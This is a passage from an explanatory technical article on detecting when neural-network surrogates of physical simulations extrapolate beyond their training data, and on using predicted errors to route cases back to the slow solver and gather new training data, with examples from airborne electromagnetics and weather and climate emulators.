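# Neural-network surrogates outside their training range: detecting extrapolation and using uncertainty to collect new data

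## What it means for a surrogate to extrapolate

A surrogate, or emulator, is a fast model that reproduces the output of a slow simulation or measurement, called the reference method. Engineers run the reference method on a limited set of inputs and fit a model to the input-output pairs. They have long used polynomials and statistical interpolators for this. Many now use neural networks, which can take a whole temperature field or a three-dimensional map of the ground as one input.

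A surrogate can be fast enough to make an otherwise impractical calculation possible. In *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion*, Chung, Lockwood and Caers (2026) trained a surrogate for surveys in which an aircraft induces currents in the ground and records how the resulting magnetic field decays. Geophysicists infer the ground's electrical conductivity from this decay. A numerical solver takes 38.8 seconds to simulate one decay. It would have taken about 26,300 years to interpret the 2.1 million soundings (measurement points) of one Western Australian survey, using 10,000 candidate models of the ground for each, whereas the surrogate took 24.9 seconds.

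Such a surrogate is accurate for ground that resembles its training examples. For other ground, its output looks just as normal but may be badly wrong.

### Why no warning appears

A trained network is a fixed chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it returns an output for any numbers of the right format. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) explains what a network computes far from its training data. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero on one side of a breakpoint and a straight line on the other. A network of these units computes f(x) = Wx + b, with different constants W and b in each region of the input space. Training places the breakpoints where the data require the function to bend. Beyond the last data point, nothing requires another bend, so the outermost straight piece continues forever.

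Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at 3 is 6, so beyond that point the ReLU network roughly follows the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 the line gives 27, but the true value is 36, and the gap grows as (x − 3)². The sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because sigmoid units level off at both ends. The network with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Each network performs the same arithmetic on these inputs as on inputs from its training range.

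A prediction that keeps rising or falling in a straight line is easy to spot as wrong once it has gone far enough. Rocha and colleagues also discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the predictions of networks with many inputs drifted, far from the training data, toward a constant close to the best constant guess for the training set. This may be the worse failure for an engineer, because a plausible mid-range value arouses less suspicion.

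### Five ways to draw the training range

A surrogate extrapolates when it predicts for an input outside its training range, the region of inputs that its training data cover. Engineers draw the boundary of this region in at least five ways.

The simplest definition of the training range is a box bounded by the smallest and largest training value of each input. The convex hull is tighter. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. An alpha shape, which Edelsbrunner and colleagues introduced in 1983, follows the data more closely still. In two dimensions, it is roughly the region left after removing every place that a disc of fixed radius can cover without covering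 a training point. Scherding, Rigas and colleagues (2023), in *RONAALP*, a method for speeding up simulations of very fast air flow, judged the radius hard to tune and alpha shapes poorly suited to many dimensions.

A density estimate places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps together, which gives a measure of familiarity without a sharp boundary. An input counts as unfamiliar where the sum is low.

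Distance from the training data can be measured in the network's internal features instead of the input space. The last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, and the output is usually a weighted sum of them. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) defines a score in that layer as the average distance from a new input to its K nearest training inputs. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) applies the same idea to models of the forces between atoms. That field also uses an extrapolation grade, which exceeds 1 when an input lies beyond what the training features span.

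The five definitions can disagree even on a simple ring of data. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* that the convex hull of points on a circle includes the empty middle. Suppose a surrogate has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and 36 training points spaced every 10 degrees around a circle of radius 1. Suppose also that the true function depends only on x₁ and the network has learned to ignore x₂. The eraser has radius 0.5, and each density bump extends 0.2 from its training point.

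| Training range drawn by | Centre of the circle (0, 0) | New point on the circle, at 45° | Point above the circle (0, 1.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits per input | inside | inside | outside |
| Convex hull | inside | outside, by 0.004 | outside |
| Alpha shape | outside | outside, by 0.004 | outside |
| Data density | outside | inside | outside |
| Distance in internal features | inside | inside | inside |

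No two rows match. The centre is as far from the data as a point within the circle can be, and both the box and the hull contain it. The new point at 45 degrees is a typical input for this surrogate, but it falls outside the hull because the straight edges between neighbouring training points cut inside the circle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that, for data of this kind, a new sample lies outside the hull of the others with probability 1. An eraser with a radius above 1 no longer fits inside the ring, so the centre counts as within the training range.

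The feature row happens to be correct for all three points, because the true output at the centre equals the output at the training point (0, 1). If the function had depended on distance from the centre, and the network had learned that distance as its feature, the centre would have been far from every training input in feature space.

The hull stops being useful when there are many inputs. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the training set holds more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. The formula gives about 50 points for 20 inputs and about 11 trillion for 100 inputs. Learned features did not solve the problem. Using 30 features from a pretrained image network, they found that 14% of test images of handwritten digits fell inside the hull of the training images. For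 two photograph collections the figure was 1% or less. If extrapolating means predicting outside the hull, nearly every successful image classifier extrapolates all the time. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise calls the hull useless once dimensions outnumber data points.

Feature distance has a different weakness in that it depends on having the right features. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses the example of sin x with training data between −π and π. If the features are sin x and cos x, every input beyond those limits lands on the same circle as the training data. Treating those inputs as familiar is correct for sin x but would be badly wrong for x². Networks can also lose distinctions that matter. In *Adaptive Catalyst Discovery Using Multicriteria Bayesian Optimization with Representation Learning* (2024), a plain network trained on catalyst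 structures placed unfamiliar structures among the training ones in its feature space, so their feature distances would have been small. This effect is known as feature collapse.

### Outside the range and wrong

A ReLU network trained on y = |x| over an interval that includes zero extrapolates with essentially no error, as Rocha and colleagues note, because the true function continues in straight lines. Their two conditions for this kind of success are that the network can represent the function exactly and that the training data include every place where the function bends. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth meets the first condition but not the second, and it fails on the other forty-seven teeth.

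Wade and Teferra (2026), in *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation*, measured how closely extrapolation corresponds to prediction error in a physical problem. Their reference method computes the steady temperature of a two-dimensional region with an irregular heat source, whose shape is set by four random numbers. They trained networks on up to 400 sources and tested them on 1,500 others. They marked each test case outside the convex hull of the training inputs, and separately marked each case where the network's highest predicted temperature exceeded the highest it had predicted on its training set.

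All the significant errors came from marked cases, and the worst was 15.6 times the mean error. Inputs outside the hull did not necessarily produce large errors, but cases with an out-of-range predicted temperature consistently did. In the hottest test case, the true peak was 783 K, about 17 K above anything in the training data. The network predicted a flattened peak, 5.7 K above its previous maximum.

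More training data helped only when it covered new conditions. For a network trained to satisfy the heat equation, the largest test error fell from 61 K with 100 training sources to 10 K with 300. It stayed there with 400 because the last hundred random draws included no hotter case. Wade and Teferra also gave hard training cases extra weight. In a version of the problem with a wider spread of temperatures, this cut the largest training error from 16 K to 7 K but raised the largest test error from 77 K to 97 K.

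Their output check needs only one run of the network and works for any number of inputs, but the network's output must exceed its old maximum at least slightly. The check would therefore miss a network whose output drifts to a constant, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The problem also has only four inputs, so the hull still has some meaning.

Other results are just as mixed. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) reports tests of surrogates for a robot arm bent by tendons, on designs up to 20% beyond the training limits. One network's error levelled off and was the lowest at the largest departures, where it was fairly acceptable. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), a surrogate for an evolving alloy had an error below 5% for one composition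 within its training time span, but the error reached 15–20% beyond that span.

A surrogate has some error even inside its training range, so calling a prediction wrong requires a tolerance. Schultz and colleagues, who work on materials data, count a prediction as good if it beats guessing the average. They tested whether a density score could pick out the good predictions. On a steel-strength dataset, the score separated good groups of predictions from bad ones perfectly, but it did much less well on single predictions, since a surrogate can be right about one unfamiliar input by luck. The area under the precision–recall curve was 1.00 for groups (chance level 0.47) and 0.68 for single predictions (chance level 0.49).

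### Error bars and where they hold

A surrogate's error bar reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the outputs themselves, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Both are present in the airborne survey. Chung and colleagues put the measurement noise at 8% of the signal plus a floor of 0.01 femtotesla. Improving the surrogate does not reduce this noise. The surrogate's own error fell roughly as n^−0.46 as the number of training soundings n rose from 60 to 1,000, so each doubling removed a little over a quarter of it. With the final training set, the median surrogate error was 0.28 times the noise's standard deviation. If the reference method is a deterministic solver, the surrogate's uncertainty about it is all epistemic.

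Chung and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble of five copies of the network, trained on the same data from different random starting values. Inside the training range, the shared data make the copies' predictions similar. Outside it, the data constrain the copies less and their predictions spread, although they can also agree on a wrong answer.

An error bar is calibrated when real errors are as large as it implies. The usual check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Chung and colleagues simulated 400 grounds that the surrogate had not trained on and used the surrogate to infer each one from its signal. Their 50% intervals for conductivity contained the true value 50.6% of the time, the 80% intervals 79.3%, the 90% intervals 88.7% and the 95% intervals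 92.4%.

All 400 grounds came from the same geological description as the training data. That description defines the calibration range, the region of inputs where the error bars have been checked against real errors. Good coverage in this range is not evidence of good coverage outside it. Calibration methods such as conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data, have the same limitation.

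Predictions and error bars can also fail separately. Schultz and colleagues argue that a model with large errors still gives useful information about an input if it estimates those errors accurately, so their scheme can count such an input as inside the model's domain.

### From a score to a decision

A detector scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. Chung and colleagues use the ensemble's spread as the score and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of that spread on validation data from the training region, so the detector flags about 5% of inputs from that region. They trained the surrogate on simulated soundings for the Capricorn region of Western Australia and tested it, without further training, on simulated soundings for four other regions.

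| Region | Surrogate's error | Share of soundings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Capricorn (training region) | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| Northeastern Wisconsin | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| Denmark | 6.6% | 0.8% |
| Zeeland, the Netherlands | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| Seward Peninsula, Alaska | 67.7% | 32.8% |

All four new regions show distribution shift, meaning that the inputs met in use differ from those used in training. In Wisconsin and Denmark the shift did little harm, and the detector flagged almost no soundings, as it should. It flagged many more in Zeeland and Seward. Chung and colleagues consider this pattern a success, and it is one for ranking regions. It is less reassuring for individual soundings, because two thirds of those in Seward fell below the threshold even though the surrogate was off by 67.7% in that region.

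The threshold determines the balance between wasted solver runs and missed errors. To judge a score independently of the threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores above a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not measure how many inputs will need the reference method. A detector that automatically sends flagged inputs to the reference method is called a gate, and the share of inputs it sends is the deferral fraction. The gate in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) had an AUC of 0.996 but a median deferral fraction of 96.8%.

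### The loop from detection to new data

Flagged inputs are also candidates for new training data, and that turns the detector into part of a cycle:

1. The surrogate predicts an output.
2. The detector computes a score for the input.
3. The program compares the score with the threshold.
4. Below the threshold it accepts the prediction; above it, it defers to the reference method.
5. The reference method supplies the correct output, which becomes a label.
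6. The surrogate trains again with the new label included.

Engineers vary the order and often label in batches. Active learning is the general name for using the current model to choose which inputs the reference method labels next, and the acquisition function is the formula that ranks the candidates. The idea is older than today's networks. In optimal experimental design, statisticians place new measurements where they will most reduce the variance of a fitted model. In query by committee, several models are trained on the same labelled data, and the inputs on which they disagree most are labelled next.

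Scherding and colleagues detect extrapolation and update their surrogate during a simulation of air flowing over a flat plate at ten times the speed of sound. Their reference method is a software library that returns the properties of the hot, reacting gas at every grid point. The surrogate compresses the state of the gas into two numbers and interpolates from 200 reference points, called centres, in that compressed space. The extrapolation score is the distance to the nearest centre, and the program flags a state when this score exceeds the average distance between a centre and its closest neighbours. Every 100 time steps, the program uses the flagged states to add centres and refits the surrogate.

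The number of centres grew to 602 and levelled off, and by then the surrogate computed gas properties 75% faster than the library. A run of 1,000 steps took only 5% longer with updating than without it. When Scherding and colleagues ran the simulation without updating, using a surrogate trained on the same approximate starting data, the simulation became unstable and crashed.

Retraining a surrogate on new data can make it less accurate on regions it was trained on earlier. When Chung and colleagues trained their network on five regions one after another, using only the newest region's data each time, the error on Capricorn rose from 5.2% to 9.6%. They then mixed in stored examples from earlier regions and penalised any change from the previous version's predictions on those examples. With these changes, the Capricorn error fell to 4.0%, and the Seward error, which was 67.7% before the network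 was trained on that region, ended at 11.5%. A new version is rejected if its error on any earlier region rises by both more than a quarter and more than one percentage point.

On the real Western Australian survey, the ensemble check flagged no sounding within the range of flying heights used in training. The surrogate received only conductivity maps drawn from the geological description it had trained on, so the check had little extrapolation to detect. In a separate test, Chung and colleagues compared the recorded signals with those that the description could produce, and the description failed on 63 of 190 flight lines. The problem on those lines was the maps themselves, whereas the ensemble's spread bears on whether the surrogate reproduces the solver for the maps it receives.

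## Weather models: a second network that predicts the first one's error

An ensemble estimates a surrogate's error indirectly, from the disagreement between copies of the network. A more direct way is to measure the surrogate's errors against the reference method and train a second network to predict them. Climate modellers developed this approach in the 2000s so that they could use neural networks inside simulations that run for decades, long enough for even rare errors to damage the results.

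A weather or climate model divides the atmosphere into columns of air and steps them forward in time. Separate routines, called parameterizations, handle processes that the grid cannot represent directly. The radiation scheme, which computes how sunlight and infrared radiation heat or cool each layer of a column, is usually the slowest of these routines, so many models call it only about once per simulated hour. The scheme is well suited to emulation because its inputs and outputs are well defined and modellers can run it as often as needed to produce training data.

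### The emulator, the error network and the threshold

Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008), in *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*, emulated the sunlight part of the radiation scheme in a climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. Their network has one hidden layer of 55 neurons. It takes more than 200 numbers describing an atmospheric column and returns about 50, mainly the heating rate at each level in kelvin per day. It ran about 20 times faster than the original scheme.

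No training set fills an input space of more than 200 dimensions. The training set here came from simulations and covered ordinary conditions well, but it had few examples from the "far corners", the combinations of inputs that rare events produce. Large errors occurred only for these combinations and were scattered at random over the globe. A 50-year simulation has about 440,000 hourly steps at every grid point, and a large error could occur at any of them.

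Their remedy, the compound parameterization, combines the original scheme, its emulator and a quality check that chooses between them. They first considered simple statistical tests like those weather services apply to observations. These raised too many false alarms, each replacing a fast, accurate answer with a slow one, so they trained an error network instead.

The target for the error network is the emulator's root-mean-square error over one column:

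error(i) = √[ (1/L) · Σⱼ (Y(i, j) − Y_NN(i, j))² ]

Here i is the column, j runs over its L levels, Y is the original scheme's output and Y_NN is the emulator's. The error network receives the same inputs as the emulator and returns this one number. At every grid point and time step, the program then works as follows:

1. The error network predicts the emulator's error for the column.
2. The program compares the prediction with a threshold.
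3. If the prediction is below the threshold, the program runs the emulator and uses its output.
4. If it is above the threshold, the program runs the original scheme, uses that output, and saves the input and output in an auxiliary training set.

Krasnopolsky and colleagues ran 50-year simulations with several thresholds and chose 0.5 K/day, roughly the emulator's mean error plus two standard deviations. At that threshold, errors did not accumulate and the simulation lost almost no speed.

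Krasnopolsky and colleagues think that correcting the first network, instead of predicting its errors with a second, is possible in theory but hardly possible in practice. The errors come from gaps in the training data, and mapping those gaps in a space of a thousand or so dimensions would be a large project of its own. The program also can't subtract the predicted error from the emulator's output, because the error network returns one positive number for the whole column, which doesn't show whether the output is too high or too low, or at which level.

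### What the error network caught

On a test set of more than 100,000 columns, the predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The relationship was linear for small errors and curved for large ones. The gate mainly affected the extremes.

| Error in heating rate, K/day | Emulator alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, all levels | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Root-mean-square error, lowest level | 0.43 | 0.30 |
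| Largest negative error | −46.1 | −9.2 |
| Largest positive error | 13.6 | 9.5 |

The gate rejected fewer than 1% of the emulator's outputs, and errors above roughly 5 to 10 K/day became about ten times rarer. But the gate still accepted some bad columns. One had an error of 9.2 K/day at one of its 26 levels, which means its column error was at least 1.8 K/day, more than three times the threshold.

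An emulator's output changes the next state it receives, so a test on stored data cannot show whether it is safe inside a simulation. Krasnopolsky and colleagues therefore compared 50-year runs. Without the gate, the emulator's error rose from about 0.07 to about 0.14 K/day between the 24th and 25th simulated years. The error network predicted this rise closely, and switching on the gate removed it. The original scheme replaced the emulator at 0.05–0.1% of grid points in most time steps and never at more than about 0.6%, so the calculation remained about 20 times faster than the original.

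The ungated run recovered from its period of large errors, and Krasnopolsky and colleagues could only speculate about why those errors affected the model when other large ones did not. Errors did more damage in their second application, an ocean wave model. The exact calculation of how waves exchange energy takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as everything else in that model, so they trained an emulator on about 5,000 examples. When the emulator was used alone, its errors built up until the simulated sea no longer resembled the training data, and the waves failed to grow in a strong wind.

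This model uses a different detector, an inverse network that reconstructs the emulator's input from its output. The program compares the reconstructed input with the real one and switches to the exact calculation if the gap is large. With this check, the waves grew realistically over a 24-hour test, and tighter thresholds brought the result closer to that of the exact calculation.

### Retraining on the rejected cases

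Each time the gate rejects a column, the original scheme computes the correct answer for an input that the emulator probably handles badly. Krasnopolsky and colleagues proposed briefly retraining the emulator once enough of these records had accumulated in the auxiliary training set, so that it could follow a changing climate, but they left the experiment for later work. Krasnopolsky (2020), in *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics*, adds that the forecasting model also changes, for example when its developers replace the cloud scheme or refine the grid. He expects brief retraining to work only for a while, after which the emulator needs full retraining on a new data set. The briefly retrained version stays in use until the full retraining is finished.

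Belochitski and Krasnopolsky (2021), in *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations*, showed how such a change can break an emulator that has no gate. They installed radiation emulators built in 2011 for one US forecasting system in the 2021 version of another. With the new system's cloud scheme, the infrared radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere took physically impossible values, so they put the old cloud scheme back. The emulators' list of inputs had not changed, but with the new cloud scheme the model carried 12 quantities forward in time instead of 7. They suspect that this produced combinations of inputs absent from the training data.

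With the old cloud scheme, the emulators ran stably in two seven-month simulations, and their average heating rates were within 2–3% of the original scheme's. The carbon dioxide concentration was 409 parts per million, against 350–380 in the training data, so the emulators could handle that extrapolation, though they could not handle the one caused by the clouds.

Jing, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried the retraining step without an error network. In *Machine learning based radiative parameterization scheme and its performance*, they emulated the radiation scheme of the China Meteorological Administration's global forecasting model. They trained the emulator on data from a full year of simulations, including 4.9 terabytes for sunlight alone, but 18% of their first 50 ten-day forecasts failed before the end. They traced most of these failures to extrapolation in extreme conditions, such as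 typhoons and very cold air at high latitudes.

Jing and colleagues added the samples from the interrupted runs to the training set and retrained the same network. All 50 forecasts then finished. They also limited the emulator's outputs to physically reasonable values and calculated the infrared heating rate from the predicted energy fluxes, but in their tests the broader training data mattered most.

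Finishing the same 50 forecasts is weak evidence, since some of them had supplied the new training data. A trial on forecasts for January and July 2024 is more convincing. The model with the emulator, which now runs daily, was about as accurate as the operational model, though worse for wind near the ground, and its radiation calculation was about eight times faster. Here the emulator's failures were detected when forecasts crashed. A gate would have collected similar examples without losing the forecasts.

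### Unfamiliar clouds in Korean forecasts

Song, Roh and Park (2021), in *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator*, tested compound parameterization under deliberate distribution shift. Their radiation emulator is about 60 times faster than the original scheme, so returning to the original even occasionally adds considerable run time. They compared an error network with a simpler detector, the cloud fraction, which they chose because the emulator is less reliable where there is cloud. The error network worked best in what they call passive use, but the cloud rule was better in active use and gave the lowest error overall. They made up for the added run time by calling the radiation calculation less often, which kept the speed-up at 60 times.

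*Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance* describes tests of the emulator with 14 cloud schemes that were not in its training data. In a simulated squall line, a narrow band of severe storms, these schemes raised the errors in heating rates and energy fluxes by 8.6–41.3% compared with the scheme used in training. Compound parameterization cut the errors by 26.5–50.4%. In realistic forecasts, the unfamiliar cloud schemes also made the emulator differ more from the scheme it emulates. But the predicted air temperature at a height of two metres came 0.9–5.4% closer to observations, so a larger emulation error does not always mean a worse forecast.

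*Impact of Horizontal Resolution on the Robustness of Radiation Emulators* (2023) then simulated the squall line on grids from 5 km down to 0.25 km, with an emulator trained on 288 million examples of real weather around Korea on a 5 km grid. The error network had the same inputs and size as the emulator, and its single output was the average error in the column's heating rates. The thresholds, 1.03 K/day for infrared and 0.48 K/day for sunlight, came from the earlier cloud study, where the researchers chose them so that the gated emulator would take about three times as long as the plain one. Krasnopolsky and colleagues instead chose their 0.5 K/day threshold by watching errors accumulate.

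On the 5 km grid, the gate reduced the error by about 27% for both kinds of heating rate and by 16.8% for both kinds of energy flux. The calculation took 3.23 to 4.21 times as long as with the emulator alone, but was still 14 to 19 times faster than with the original scheme. If the error network takes as long to run as the emulator, these times imply that the gate sent roughly 2–4% of columns to the original scheme. Deferring a small fraction of columns can therefore remove most of a large speed-up.

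The gated emulator was not clearly more accurate than the original scheme called less often. Its heating-rate errors on the 5 km grid were 2.61 K/day for infrared and 1.21 K/day for sunlight. In an earlier test, calling the original scheme one thirtieth as often gave errors of 2.57 and 1.20 K/day. That test used a longer time step, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gated emulator has little advantage for storms so different from its training data.

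The infrared heating error was larger on finer grids. Without the gate, it was 19–128% higher on grids of 3 km or less than on the 5 km grid. With the gate, it was 13–72% higher, so much of the error remained. Some of it must come from columns whose error was below the threshold, and some may come from columns that the error network wrongly passed, but the reported averages do not show how much comes from each.

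### Networks that predict their own error

A single network can also make a prediction and estimate its error. Howard, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning*, emulated a model that calculates what a satellite should observe for a given state of the atmosphere. Forecasters need this calculation to compare their model with satellite data. The calculation is so slow that the US forecasting system uses only about 0.02% of the observations from the weather satellite instrument they studied.

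The network takes 1,166 inputs and returns the expected brightness temperature in ten infrared channels, with a standard deviation for each. The training loss rewards both accurate temperatures and standard deviations that match the real errors, an approach related to networks that learn a variance or an interval. The typical temperature error was 0.3 K, and it was below 0.1 K for nine of the ten channels under clear skies. In a simple speed test, the emulator was about five times faster than the original model.

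The predicted errors were about 20% too small overall. The network predicted small errors well but underestimated large ones. Larger predicted errors still tended to go with larger real errors, which is enough to set a threshold on the predicted error. Howard and colleagues propose using the emulator only where its predicted error is low, and either discarding the other observations or running the original model on them. Discarding them loses little because so many observations go unused anyway.

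They have not yet tried the threshold in a forecasting system. The good calibration also may not hold in another season, because the test data were close to the training data. They randomly split 151 simulated satellite scans from a single month, spaced six hours apart, so most test scans had a training scan from a few hours earlier or later.

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, replaced the yes-or-no gate with a blend of a neural network and a climate model's conventional storm scheme. The network predicts the effect of storm clouds and has a second output that predicts the network's error. When the predicted error is high, the conventional scheme gets more weight. They could tune the blend against observations, and several versions outperformed the conventional scheme, for example on rainfall statistics.

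The network learned from much more detailed storm simulations inside a different climate model, so the conventional scheme is only a fallback, and its outputs cannot serve as correct answers for retraining. Heuer and colleagues added random noise to the networks' inputs during training, and the simulations then remained stable for 20 years with or without the conventional scheme, so their stability did not depend on the blending.

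### Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction

The idea of an error network is not specific to weather. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, developed a general version, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. They start from the expected loss of a prediction. Suppose that the true output at x has mean μ(x) and random scatter with variance σ²(x), and that the surrogate predicts f(x). With squared error, the expected loss is:

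R(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty, and DEUP treats the second as the epistemic uncertainty. DEUP trains an error network e(x) to predict the total loss, then subtracts an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty to get u(x) = e(x) − a(x). If the reference method is deterministic, a(x) is zero; otherwise, repeated measurements at the same input give an estimate of it.

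Lahlou and colleagues argue that an error network captures mistakes that an ensemble's disagreement misses, which are those that all its networks make because they are too simple or because training pushes them the same way. The error network learns from these mistakes directly, provided they appear in its training data.

DEUP therefore needs errors measured on data the surrogate was not trained on. A flexible network can match its training points almost exactly, so an error network trained on its errors at those points would predict tiny errors everywhere. With a fixed training set, this means holding some data back, measuring the surrogate's errors on it and training the error network on those errors.

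Holding data back to train the error network is wasteful when each label requires a lot of computation, as in active learning. Lahlou and colleagues instead use each new label twice. They first record the current surrogate's error on that input as an example for the error network, then add the input and its label to the surrogate's training set. To get the first examples, they split the initial data into several parts, train a surrogate on all but one and measure its errors on the part left out. The auxiliary training set of a compound parameterization could supply examples in the same way, if the program also ran the emulator on the rejected columns.

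Retraining the surrogate also makes some of the error network's training data out of date. Once the surrogate has trained on a new point, its error there usually falls sharply, but the error network's example for that point still contains the old, large error. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error network extra inputs that describe the current training set, such as the density of training points near x and the variance of a model fitted to them. In their experiments, x alone was not enough. Krasnopolsky and colleagues use only x, which is reasonable while the emulator stays fixed. Retraining the emulator on the auxiliary set would make the old error predictions invalid, so the error network would need retraining too.

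### An objection to learning uncertainty from a loss

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, question whether a network can learn its epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss. They study classifiers that output a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single probability. For a coin, the distribution over the chance of heads might be concentrated near 0.7 or spread between 0.4 and 0.9. Its spread is supposed to represent the epistemic uncertainty.

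A common way to train these networks is to average an ordinary loss over the distribution. With squared error, if the belief has mean m and variance v, and the outcome y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the average loss is:

(m − y)² + v

The network can lower this loss by reducing v to zero, whatever the data are. The loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the chance of heads is 0.7, both after 7 heads in 10 tosses and after 7,000 heads in 10,000. The network should be far less certain after 10 tosses, but the loss doesn't reward it for that.

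Bengs and colleagues trace the problem to missing ground truth. A network can learn a probability from many observed outcomes, but no data show how uncertain it ought to be about that probability. A penalty on overconfident distributions keeps the reported uncertainty from collapsing to zero, but the penalty then partly determines how large that uncertainty is.

They mention DEUP as a separate approach that their proofs do not cover. Lahlou and colleagues reply that DEUP avoids the problem because its error network's prediction depends on the training set as well as the input, so it can change as data accumulate. I think there is a more basic reply for surrogates of a deterministic solver.

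The surrogate's error can be measured by running the solver on an input the surrogate was not fitted to and taking the difference between the two outputs. The error network is trained to predict this difference. The objection about missing ground truth therefore does not apply to inputs where someone has run the solver, but the error network may still be wrong about inputs unlike any of those.

### The error network extrapolates too

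An error network is itself a surrogate, and its training range covers only inputs where someone has measured the first network's error. Errors outside that range can be much larger. Suppose the true function is x², the training data cover 0 to 1, and the surrogate can only be a straight line. The best fit is x − 1/6, and its error is at most 0.167 within the training range. At x = 3 the true value is 9 and the line gives 2.83, so the error is 6.17.

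Suppose an error model has learned the errors between 0 and 1 perfectly. Its prediction at x = 3 depends on how it continues beyond the data. It may level off and repeat its edge value, as networks with sigmoid-type units, such as the Korean error network, tend to do. Or it may continue in a straight line, as a ReLU network does.

| x | Real error | Error model that levels off | Error model that continues in a straight line |
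|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.167 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 6.17 | 0.167 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 90.2 | 0.167 | 9.17 |

At x = 3, the error model that levels off underestimates the error by a factor of 37. The straight-line version underestimates it by a factor of about three, and its shortfall grows with x.

A gate rejects an input whenever the predicted error is above the threshold, even if the prediction is inaccurate. If the threshold is the mean error plus two standard deviations, as in the climate model, it comes to 0.14 in this example. The edge value of 0.167 is just above that, so the gate would reject x = 3 even with the error model that levels off, but only because the straight line happens to fit worst at the edge. The line y = x, by contrast, matches x² exactly at 0 and 1, so its error is zero at the edge but 6 at x = 3. An error model that repeats the edge value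 would predict no error at x = 3, and the gate would accept the answer.

The results from weather models are consistent with this. The 0.87 correlation came from test columns produced by the same climate model as the training data. The training data included a few cases similar to the rare conditions in those columns, so the error network could learn from them. The satellite emulator underestimated its largest errors even on scans from the same month as its training data. Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate novelty detector, which checks whether an input resembles the training data, might be more reliable outside the training distribution, but they chose the predicted error because it is easier to implement.

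The inverse network in the wave model has some protection against this. It also extrapolates on unfamiliar inputs, but when it fails, the reconstruction is usually poor and the score rises, whereas a failing error network can just as easily give a low score.

Another option is to deliberately measure errors outside the surrogate's training range. In the example, fitting the line only to data between 0 and 0.7 gives an error of at most 0.08 in that interval but 0.38 at x = 1. An error model trained on both errors, with distance from the training data as an input, can learn that errors grow with distance. DEUP's error model can be trained this way, on errors from inside or outside the surrogate's training distribution. The error model still has to extrapolate how fast errors grow beyond the furthest measured point.

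Saving only rejected inputs also fills the auxiliary training set with cases that the error network already flagged, while the bad inputs that the gate accepts stay unlabelled. Sending a small random share of accepted inputs to the reference method would reveal some of these bad inputs. For an emulator 20 times faster than the original scheme, checking 1 input in 1,000 would add about 2% to the emulator's run time.

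## Paired networks that learn an interval and choose the next experiment

An error network returns one number, the likely size of an error. A related design has a second network return the lower and upper ends of an interval that should contain the measured value. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Adaptive Sampling to Reduce Epistemic Uncertainty Using Prediction Interval-Generation Neural Networks*, use such intervals to choose the next experiment. Their method, ASPINN, is intended for nitrogen fertilizer trials on winter wheat. The reference method here is a field trial, which takes a growing season, and crop rotation often allows one only every other year.

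The most profitable nitrogen rate depends on the shape of the whole curve relating yield to nitrogen. ASPINN is therefore designed to reduce uncertainty at every rate, whereas many sampling methods search only for the input with the highest output.

### How the interval network learns

ASPINN's first network learns to predict the yield by minimising squared error. The second network returns a lower bound L and an upper bound U. Its loss, DualAQD, comes from an earlier paper, Morales and Sheppard's *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* (2025). One term pulls both bounds toward the measured value y, averaged over a batch of training examples:

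width term = average of (|U − y| + |y − L|)

The other term pushes the bounds apart:

coverage term = exp(ξ − d_U) + exp(ξ − d_L)

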